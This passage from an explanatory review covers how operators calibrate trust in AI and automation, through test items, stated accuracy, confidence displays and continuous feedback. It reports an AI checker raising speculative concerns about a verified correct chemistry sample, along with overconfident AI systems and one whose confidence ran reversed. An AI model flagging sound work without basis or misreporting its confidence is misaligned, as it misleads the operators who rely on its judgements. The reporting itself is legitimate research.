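Researchers can also use test items to measure the machine. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes giving an AI that checks scientific work both flawed samples and a verified correct one. In an organic chemistry demonstration, the AI missed two deviations but found them after the researchers sent a message that appealed to authority and asked it to recheck. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct sample. The researchers ran each test only once, so the results are exploratory, but they suggest that an AI's score can depend on the wording of the request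 as well as the choice of items.

People may also read too much into a good test score. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Test items should therefore cover each kind of work operators will use the aid for.

### Stated accuracy

Developers often test an aid before release and tell operators from the start how accurate it was. But He, Bharos and Gadiraju warn in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* that accuracy on one dataset is an unreliable guide to how the aid will perform on a different kind of data.

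Lu and Yin's second experiment shows how such a figure can mislead. Each model's figure described only the first 20 cases, on which people felt confident. People relied more on the model with the higher figure, even though all the models made identical predictions on the last ten cases.

Stating a system's accuracy also can't help people tell which of its answers are wrong. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) reports that information about a machine learning system, including its performance, made people follow both its correct and incorrect recommendations more often.

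### The machine's own confidence

A machine's confidence can vary from one answer to the next, so it could help operators decide which answers to accept. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, confidence levels improved people's judgement of when to follow an AI, but a chart of past performance did not. But many AI systems are overconfident, and an operator who fully trusts their stated confidence will rely on them too much.

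Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this. They showed 200 people brief displays of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants judged whether the AI was right and received feedback after every trial. There were in fact equal numbers of each colour, so participants could learn only from the AI's confidence and the feedback. The AI was right half the time. For some participants its confidence was too high or too low, and for others it was reversed, so that the AI was more confident when it was wrong.

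| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct almost completely for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence, but 44% of those given the reversed confidence signal were still right on at most 60% of the last 20 trials. The task was easier than most real ones, because the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have scored 97%.

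These participants also needed feedback to learn what the confidence levels meant. An operator who never sees the correct answers would not get this feedback, so an AI's confidence can replace ground truth only if someone else has already checked that it matches the AI's accuracy. Warning operators that it does not match may lead them to underuse the AI. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who received support in judging the AI's confidence trusted a miscalibrated AI less, and its poor calibration led to more disuse. They distrusted its predictions as well as its confidence, even though an overconfident AI can still be more accurate than its user.

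### Displays of what the machine is doing

Operators can sometimes judge whether to rely on a machine from its current state instead of its past results. In the dissertation *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, Seppelt (2009) studied this approach for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Seppelt proposed giving drivers continuous visual and auditory information about how close the system is to its operating limits. The older detection studies use "continuous feedback" differently, to mean reporting after each trial whether an answer was right.

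A driver who can see on a display that the system is nearing its braking limit can take over before it fails, without needing a record of earlier failures. Seppelt concludes that such displays are a viable way to match drivers' trust to what the automation can do. They require designers who know the system's limits and sensors that detect when it is approaching them. A cruise control system can measure its speed and its distance from the car ahead, but a contrast detector that mistakes a shadow for a soldier may measure nothing that would reveal the error.
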